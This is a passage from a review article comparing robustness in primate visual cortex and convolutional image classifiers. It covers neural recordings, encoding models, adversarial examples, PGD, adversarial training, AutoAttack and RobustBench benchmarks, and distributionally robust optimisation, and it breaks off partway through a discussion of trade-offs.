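# Adversarial and distributional robustness in primate and artificial vision

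## How primates and neural networks recognise objects

A visual system is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its images change. It is adversarially robust if no small change to an image alters its response much, even a change chosen to do the most harm. It is distributionally robust if it still works on a kind of image it did not learn from, such as drawings when it learned from photographs. Engineers want both properties in artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition. These properties also matter to neuroscientists, because many use the same networks as models of the visual cortex of primates, chiefly humans and macaque monkeys.

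### From the retina to the inferior temporal cortex

A car produces a different pattern of light on the eye almost every time we see it, because its position, distance, angle, lighting and background vary. A visual system has to treat these patterns as equivalent without confusing them with patterns from other objects. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, regard this as the central difficulty of recognition. They study a restricted form called "core recognition", which means identifying an object near the centre of gaze in a glance of under 200 milliseconds, with no hint beforehand.

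Primates recognise objects largely with the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas along the occipital and temporal lobes. Its stages are V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The output cells of the retina each respond, roughly speaking, to light in one small spot. Their signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to V1, where neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular place.

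Neurons in V2 are also sensitive to how edges and lines combine in natural surfaces. In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) showed awake macaques synthetic textures with this structure, and noise patterns that matched the textures in orientation and spatial frequency but lacked the structure. Responses at recording sites in V1 barely differed between the two. Sites in V2 responded somewhat more strongly to the textures than to the noise, and sites in V4 much more strongly. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* lists curved contours, textured surfaces and particular combinations of colour among the patterns that drive V4 neurons most strongly.

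IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features, and the objects that excite a neuron most tend to remain the same when the objects move or change size. Most respond to a variety of objects, though popular accounts sometimes describe them as detectors for a single thing, such as a face or a hand. One IT neuron that DiCarlo and colleagues present as typical responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, which had no obvious feature in common. Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart, whereas damage near the start of the stream blinds part of the visual field. The human counterpart of monkey IT is probably in and around the lateral occipital cortex, though anatomists have not settled exactly which areas correspond.

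The first pass through the visual areas is quick. In the recordings by Lee and colleagues, responses to high-contrast textures began on average after 47 milliseconds in V1, 56 in V2 and 74 in V4. At about 100 milliseconds, activity across much of IT differs from image to image. Responses are somewhat slower in the human brain, which is larger. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports median onsets of 139 milliseconds in the fusiform gyrus and 151 in the inferior temporal gyrus, both on the underside of the temporal lobe. The fastest behavioural responses to a single image take about 250 milliseconds in monkeys and 350 in people, including the time needed to move.

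These speeds leave little time for signals to travel back and forth between areas, which is why DiCarlo and colleagues treat core recognition as a largely one-way process. But the response keeps developing after 100 milliseconds. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face-selective cells in macaque IT. At first the cells' responses to faces followed the same features as their responses to other objects, which suits detecting that a face is present. After about 100 milliseconds, their tuning changed in less than 20 milliseconds and began to separate one face from another. Many experiments count spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears, so they average across that shift.

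### Representations and readouts

If an experimenter records from 168 neural sites in IT, each a single electrode that usually picks up several neighbouring neurons, then each image evokes 168 firing rates. These are the coordinates of a point in a 168-dimensional space. This pattern of firing rates is the representation of the image at this stage of processing. V1 and each layer of an artificial network have their own representations of the same image.

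As an object turns or moves, the point representing it moves too, and the points for all its possible views form a surface. In the retina and V1, the surfaces for different objects are tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By IT they are flatter and further apart. The processing between the retina and IT puts information about identity into a form that later neurons can use easily. It adds no new information about the image, since all of that comes from the retina.

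"Easily" here means with a simple readout, where a readout is the rule that turns a representation into a decision. The simplest useful readout is a weighted sum with a threshold, which classifies an object as a car if w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ exceeds some value, where each r is the response of one neuron and each w is a fixed weight. Geometrically, this rule places a flat boundary through the space of responses, with cars on one side. A single downstream neuron could approximate it. With a few hundred IT neurons, such a rule identifies objects accurately across moderate changes of position, size and background.

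The same rule is less accurate when applied to earlier visual areas. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) fitted readouts to recordings from V4 and IT for a task with eight object categories. When the objects varied little in position, size and angle, the V4 readouts were about as accurate as the IT readouts and human participants. When the objects varied a lot, the V4 readouts were much less accurate than the IT readouts, which stayed close to human accuracy.

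### How a network learns to classify images

The neural networks discussed here are convolutional networks, which consist of stacked layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs from a small patch of the layer below and passes it through a simple nonlinear step. The same weights apply at every position in the image. This design comes from neuroscience. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) recount in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that "complex" cells in V1 build their responses from those of "simple" cells, and that later modellers repeated this step to form a hierarchy.

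At the top sits the classifier. It computes one weighted sum per category and converts the results into probabilities with a function called softmax.

Training sets the network's weights. The programmer supplies images with their correct labels and defines a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns a low probability to the right label. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of images. Backpropagation can also keep the weights fixed and calculate how the loss would change with each pixel, which became important later.

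Labelled images usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Its autumn 2011 release held about 15 million of them in 22,000 categories, and a competition built on it uses 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their 2012 network, AlexNet, on both sets of images. The layer just below its classifier has 4,096 units.

The layer just below the classifier is the natural one to compare with inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The classifier only takes weighted sums of that layer's outputs, so training pushes the layer towards a representation in which weighted sums separate the categories. Recordings show that IT activity can be separated in the same way. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) call the two "loosely" equivalent in function. The word "loosely"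 matters because IT also carries information about an object's position, size and pose, and serves purposes other than choosing among 1,000 labels.

Cadieu and colleagues compared how well macaque IT responses and several neural networks supported categorisation of 1,960 images of objects from seven categories, after matching the number of units and the amount of noise. The best networks at the time performed as well as the IT sample, while older models inspired by the brain fell far short of it.

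### Predicting neurons from networks

Two representations can support the same accuracy and still differ in most other respects. A closer comparison uses an encoding model, which is a network with a fitted mapping that predicts how neurons will respond to an image.

Yamins and colleagues set out the procedure. They showed 5,760 images to two macaques for 100 milliseconds each and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They also ran the images through a network that they had selected for its performance at recognising objects. Then, for each site, they used linear regression on some of the images to find the weighted sum of network units that best reproduced the site's firing rate:

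predicted response = a₁f₁(x) + a₂f₂(x) + … + aₖfₖ(x)

Here f₁(x) to fₖ(x) are the outputs of the network's units for image x, and the a's are the fitted weights. The test measured how well the formula predicted responses to images not used in the fitting. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and no model could predict that variation, so the score is the share of the remaining variance that the formula explains.

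The top layer of the network predicted 48.5% of this explainable variance in IT, nearly double the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted 51.7% in V4, more than the top layer did, so the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas. Neural data were used only to fit the final weights. Knowing the categories does not alone explain the result, because a hypothetical model with perfect access to every label predicted IT less well.

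About half the explainable variance was still missing, and a model that predicts responses well on one set of images may not do so on another. When Shi and colleagues fitted such weights to a face cell's responses to objects, the result explained none of the variance in its responses to faces, and the reverse was also true. Still, an encoding model lets experimenters do something they cannot do with recordings alone. Because every step from pixels to predicted firing rate is a known calculation, they can compute which change to an image should raise or lower a neuron's response, and then show the animal the altered image.

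### The discovery of adversarial examples

The resemblance between networks and visual cortex was still being worked out when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found something that seemed to count heavily against it. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

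minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the network's choice of label and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, but a standard optimisation method gave good approximations. For every network and image they tested, Szegedy and colleagues found a hard-to-see change that made the network wrong. After such changes, AlexNet labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1.

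Tiny adversarial changes to an image can make a trained network change its label. This surprised researchers, who had assumed that a network able to give one label to views of an object that differ greatly pixel by pixel would also treat two nearly identical images alike. Accuracy under random noise did not reveal the weakness either. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

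The changes also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to make one digit classifier fail, and a second classifier with fewer units misclassified 20.3% of them. The second classifier made no errors under larger random noise. Some of the altered images also caused errors in networks trained on separate images.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, which random sampling would almost never hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation. If each of the n pixel values in a weighted sum can change by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of values even when ε stays fixed, whereas random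 changes mostly cancel out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes of 0.007 shift the sum by about 1,050m, as much as moving a thousand values with average-sized weights across their full range.

On this view, networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and good evidence for this is that plain linear classifiers are vulnerable too. When each pixel was changed by 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits remained legible and people could see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues used the linearity argument to design an attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method. It uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known example, pixel changes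 of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, caused a network to classify a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon" with high confidence. Researchers have since published many attacks, defences and competing explanations, and theorists are still adding to this work, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

A person still sees the altered panda as a panda. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that casual observers take such a perturbation for irrelevant noise, if they notice it at all. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a "Potemkin village" because they perform well on natural images but fail on others. The problem was more serious for anyone using networks as models of the brain. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers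 (2020) describe the challenge in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, where they write that such confident errors suggest people and networks classify images in fundamentally different ways.

The comparison was unequal, though, because researchers had computed the altered images from the network's own gradients, and nobody had the equivalent for a brain. The early demonstrations could therefore show that people were not fooled by images designed to fool AlexNet, but not whether other changes, just as small, would mislead a human observer or disturb a primate's neurons.

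They had even less bearing on larger and more ordinary changes to images. High accuracy on ImageNet means that a network can label photographs much like those it trained on, but people regularly face images unlike most of what they have seen before. So there are two questions about primate vision, which may have different answers. One is whether it resists small changes chosen to disrupt it the most, and the other is whether it still works when the kind of image changes.

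## Adversarial robustness and how it is measured

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network wrong. Most researchers now fix the largest change allowed and look for the one that does the most harm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that the field still uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

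Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. The perturbation δ contains one number for each pixel value, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those no larger than a pixel budget ε. E is the average over the images the network has to classify and their labels.

In the formula, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an image can cause, and finding it amounts to attacking the network. The outer minimum defends against this attack by finding weights that make the worst loss low on average. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unperturbed images instead.

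If the worst loss for an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network, including any found by future attacks. But this guarantee covers only perturbations in the set S, so the network may still fail on a slightly larger change or a rotated image. The definition also assumes that y is still the correct label after the perturbation, which is not always true. The same definition can be used without labels by replacing L with the shift in a single neuron's firing rate.

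Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy on unaltered images is called clean accuracy.

### The size of a perturbation

A budget needs a measure of size, and two are common. One is the ℓ2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues used, and the other is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value:

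‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If these values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes three of them by 1, so the change has an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every value by 4/255, four steps on the scale of an 8-bit image file, gives an ℓ2 size of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1.

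For images of this size, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. They estimated that people can still recognize objects after random changes of up to about 30.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 |
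| Random change that people tolerate (estimated limit) | 30 |
| Every value by 32/255 | 48.7 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |
| Whole image from black to white | 388 |

An ℓ2 budget of 6.1 is enough to turn twelve black pixels white while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rules that out but lets every value in the image change by up to that amount. Every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget also fits within the ℓ2 budget, but not vice versa.

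ℓ2 sizes also depend on the number of pixels. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". These images have only 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255, the usual budget for this collection, gives an ℓ2 size of just 1.74. The same number on a 224 by 224 image would be a much fainter change, of little more than 1/255 per value.

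### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, and there are far too many perturbations to try them all. The standard way to approximate it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Use backpropagation to compute how the loss would change with each pixel value.
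3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the edge of the budget. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, using the altered image.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and ∇ₓL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Suppose a value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. The gradient can change sign between steps because the other values are moving too, which is why many small steps do more harm than one big one.

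With an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, so the pixel values that most affect the loss change most. If the total perturbation grows longer than ε, the projection scales it back to length ε. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

PGD could stop at a weak perturbation and miss a much more harmful one nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, since every run could have missed a rare and much more harmful perturbation.

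### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs PGD against the current network to perturb each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It then perturbs the next batch using the updated weights.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that this lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the attack finds the true maximum. Neither assumption quite holds for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

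"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for networks trained on adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the robust network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested, 100 steps of PGD from 20 different starts. A standard network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack. CIFAR-10 was harder. With a budget of 8/255, the robust network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

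A network's robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations it produces but had no resistance to PGD. Forms of adversarial training that use less compute can still fail in this way. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that broke down in about half of its runs until a safeguard was added.

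Robust networks also have to be larger. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, not just the images themselves, and this requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks sometimes assigned every image to the same category, though they could learn the task well from unaltered images.

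Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with PGD is slow. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### White-box and transfer attacks

The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one system and tries it on another.

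A network can seem almost immune to perturbations computed on another network but still be vulnerable to those computed on itself. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to attack their robust CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Perturbations computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Those computed on a second robust network, trained separately in the same way, reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed on a standard network with the same design reduced it only to 86.0%.

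Every attack on a monkey or a person is a transfer attack, so its strength depends on how closely the network used to compute it resembles the brain. To compare networks and people more fairly, Gaziv and colleagues also tested their networks with transfer attacks, computing the perturbations on a network of the same type trained from a different random start.

### Why a failed attack proves little

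A successful attack shows that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack may simply have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

Searches for adversarial examples often fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradients that the attack computes do not show which way the loss rises. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example from networks trained on voting data. Some of these networks were so confident that their output probabilities were rounded to exactly 0 and 1. The gradient of the usual loss depends on the gap between the predicted probability of the right label and 1, so when rounding closed that gap, the gradient was zero and the attack had no direction to move in. The networks appeared robust, but the attack worked again with a loss that avoided the rounding.

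Gradient masking misled researchers for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and got past all seven. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they tested, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Both groups used adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. For instance, if a defence includes a step that blocks gradients, the attacker can compute gradients using a smooth approximation of that step.

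If accuracy rises as the perturbation budget grows, the attack is not working properly, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. A white-box attack that uses gradients is also suspect if it lowers accuracy less than a transfer attack or an attack that uses no gradients.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers used to choose the attacks for testing their own defences, and a badly tuned attack made a defence look good. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test with nothing to tune. It combines four attacks:

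- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the usual loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on the network's raw category scores, which avoids the rounding problem described above;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's output scores.

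An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it also serves as a check for gradient masking.

AutoAttack is somewhat stronger than PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that four robust ImageNet networks, attacked at a budget of 4/255, had accuracies between 46.5% and 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD, and between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. Standard networks have almost no accuracy left under attack. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all networks without adversarial training fell below 10% under AutoAttack, which made it useless for ranking them, so the study used a milder test instead.

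AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower the figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, also records these lower figures, and some of the corrections are large. One network, which included a component designed to settle into stable states, scored 71.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Adding a transfer attack from the network it was based on reduced this to 64.20%. The MeanSparse method seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was meant to improve.

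### The best results so far

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which allows ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, a standard network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 73.71%. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so allowed perturbations still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

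Most of the improvement since 2018 has come from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million tiny synthetic images in ten categories. They also measured how robustness grows with computing power and found that it levels off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same kind of perturbed images. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the field needs better methods more than bigger computers.

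In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a robust network without adversarial training. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, and they first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another. It reached 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. However, the oscillators start in random states, so the network's gradients vary from run to run, and they had to use a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradients over 20 runs. They present the RobustBench figures as context and do not claim a direct comparison. The network passed several checks for gradient masking, but given the history of unusual defences, it would be wise to wait for adaptive attacks by other groups before calling it the new record.

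On ImageNet the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. The highest robust accuracy seems to be the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported in 2024, up from a previous best of 59.6%. Their network has a clean accuracy of 83.9%. It has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finished with a short period on full-size images with stronger attacks.

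Although the network was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, it also classified 70.4% of images correctly under ℓ2 perturbations of size 2. Its accuracy was lower, at 46.7%, under ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of all the changes but allow large changes to a few pixels. So robustness to one kind of perturbation only partly carries over to others.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks tend to be less accurate than standard networks on unaltered images. Papers on robustness seldom show by how much, because they usually compare robust networks with each other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this difference for all 186 robust networks on RobustBench. It compares each network's accuracy on unaltered images with that of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture, and with that of the best standard network on record.

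| Images and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below similar standard network | Points below best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

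Comparing robust networks with similar standard networks better isolates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since the best standard networks also have newer designs and often far more training data. In this comparison, accuracy drops least for the mildest budget and most for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten. Only two of the robust networks were more accurate than their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

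These figures are approximate. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but about half of the matches overall pair a robust network with a standard network of a related design, because nobody had published a standard result for the same design. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on extra images. Where the matching standard network was not, the gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training.

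The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Bunzel found that the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The large network trained by Wang and colleagues, which is not on his list, reaches 83.9%, but the best standard network he cites had already reached 91.0% in 2022.

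## Distributional robustness and how it is measured

A network that resists slight adversarial perturbations to photographs like its training images may still fail on photographs taken in fog, or on drawings. Distributional robustness concerns failures of this kind, and researchers use the term in two senses. In optimisation theory, it means a guarantee that covers every distribution of images within a set distance of the training distribution. In most vision research, it means accuracy on particular test sets that differ from the training images.

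### The worst case over a set of distributions

A distribution gives the probability of every image and label that a network might meet. Ordinary training assumes that test images will come from the same distribution as the training images, P₀, and minimises the average loss under it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from a different problem:

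min over θ of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P [ L(θ, x, y) ] ]

As before, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss on image x with label y. The set 𝒫 contains P₀ and the distributions near it, and E_P is the average over images and labels drawn from P. The solution is the network whose highest average loss across the distributions in 𝒫 is lowest.

This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Planning for the worst plausible distribution is a compromise between planning for a single assumed distribution, which may be wrong, and planning for the worst possible day, which leads the vendor to order too little.

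The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the choice of 𝒫, and choosing 𝒫 requires a measure of distance between distributions. An f-divergence allows changes in how often each image occurs, while a Wasserstein distance allows changes to the images themselves.

### Changing how often images appear

An f-divergence compares how often two distributions produce each image:

D_f(P‖P₀) = E_P₀ [ f( p(z) / p₀(z) ) ]

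The ratio p(z)/p₀(z) is 5 if image z appears five times as often under P as under P₀. The function f is convex and equals zero when the ratio is 1, so the divergence is zero when the distributions agree. The function f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The set 𝒫 contains every distribution whose divergence from P₀ is at most some radius ρ.

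Suppose that 90% of the training images are clear and 10% are foggy, and compare two networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clear images | 2% | 5% |
| Error on foggy images | 30% | 10% |
| Average error with 10% fog | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Average error with 50% fog | 16% | 7.5% |

Network A has the lower average error on the training mix, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, so ordinary training would select it. But if fog may rise to half of all images, A's worst average error is 16% and B's is 7.5%, so B is the robust choice. The two networks have equal average error when about 13% of the images are foggy, so a small increase from the training mix's 10% is enough to reverse the ranking.

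If the share of foggy images rises from 10% in training to 50%, foggy images appear five times as often as in training and clear ones five-ninths as often. The χ² divergence is 0.1 × (5 − 1)² + 0.9 × (5/9 − 1)², or about 1.78, so the radius of 𝒫 must be at least this large to include the shift.

In this example only the share of fog can vary. A full f-divergence set also includes distributions that make individual images more common, which can change which model has the lower worst-case error. Total variation, another f-divergence, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Going from 10% to 50% fog is a shift of 0.4, but a set with radius 0.4 also includes distributions that make misclassified images 40 percentage points more common, foggy or not. The worst-case error rates are then 44.8% for A and 45.5% for B, so A again has the lower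 one. It therefore helps to build some knowledge of likely shifts into the set. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), for instance, considers shifts in the mixture of subpopulations, which is close to the fog example.

For the graded loss that training uses instead of an error count, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that preparing for the worst distribution amounts to concentrating on the hardest images. With the χ² divergence, the worst average loss is

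min over η of [ √(1 + ρ) × √( E_P₀ [ (L − η)₊² ] ) + η ]

where (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it does not. Images with losses below the threshold drop out of the average, and squaring gives the largest losses the most weight.

In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, this method reduced losses on hard inputs and rare subpopulations but usually made average performance moderately worse. It is not guaranteed to help under shifts milder than the worst case. They leave open how to choose f and ρ in general, but one of their suggestions is to divide the available data into deliberately dissimilar groups and use the differences between them as a stand-in for future shifts.

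The Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences are infinite if P includes images that P₀ could never produce. An uncertainty set built from either divergence can therefore prepare a network for a higher proportion of foggy images, but not for snow if the training distribution contains none.

### Changing the images themselves

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into another, as if the distributions were two piles of sand. For order p, it is

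W_p(P, P₀) = min over transport plans of ( E [ d(z, z₀)^p ] )^(1/p)

where a transport plan pairs each original image z₀ with the image or images z that replace it, and d is the distance between them. Because images can move, the set can include pictures that the training distribution never produces.

The order determines how unevenly an adversary can spread the changes. If the radius is ρ and the adversary alters only a tenth of the images, all by the same distance, each can move by up to ρ × 10^(1/p) at order p. This is 10ρ for order 1, about 3.2ρ for order 2 and about 1.3ρ for order 10. In the limit of infinite order, no image can move further than ρ because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, only the longest move matters, however few images make it.

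An adversary could also raise the loss by relabelling a dog as a cat. To prevent this, Sinha and colleagues set the cost of changing a label to infinity. With labels fixed in this way, a Wasserstein ball of infinite order gives back the definition of adversarial robustness:

max over P with W_∞(P, P₀) ≤ ε of E_P [ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_P₀ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training tries to minimise the right-hand side. The two sides are equal. Any distribution in the ball can be produced by moving each training image by at most ε, so no image contributes more than its worst loss within that limit, and the left-hand side cannot exceed the right. Replacing every image with its worst perturbation gives a distribution that lies in the ball and whose average loss equals the right-hand side.

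*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) points out this correspondence, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) works out the technical conditions under which it holds. Formally, adversarial robustness is therefore a special case of distributional robustness.

With a finite order, the adversary has one budget to share among all the images. Sinha and colleagues use this version, but replace the fixed budget with a penalty γ for each unit of movement. For each training image z₀, their algorithm looks for the image z that maximises L(θ, z) − γc(z, z₀), where c measures the movement from z₀ to z, and trains the network on it. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, this expression has a single peak, which gradient steps can find reliably. They can then calculate an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which PGD cannot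 provide.

A large penalty on movement keeps movements small, so Sinha and colleagues describe the method as suited to small or moderate amounts of robustness. The bound also requires smooth units. Many networks use ReLUs, which have a sharp corner at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

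One might blame the lower clean accuracy of robust networks on limited data or imperfect training. Mehrabi and colleagues studied simpler models with unlimited data and still found a trade-off in most cases. For linear regression with weights θ and a Wasserstein ball of order 2, the worst average squared error is

( √( E [ (y − θ·x)² ] ) + ε‖θ‖₂ )²

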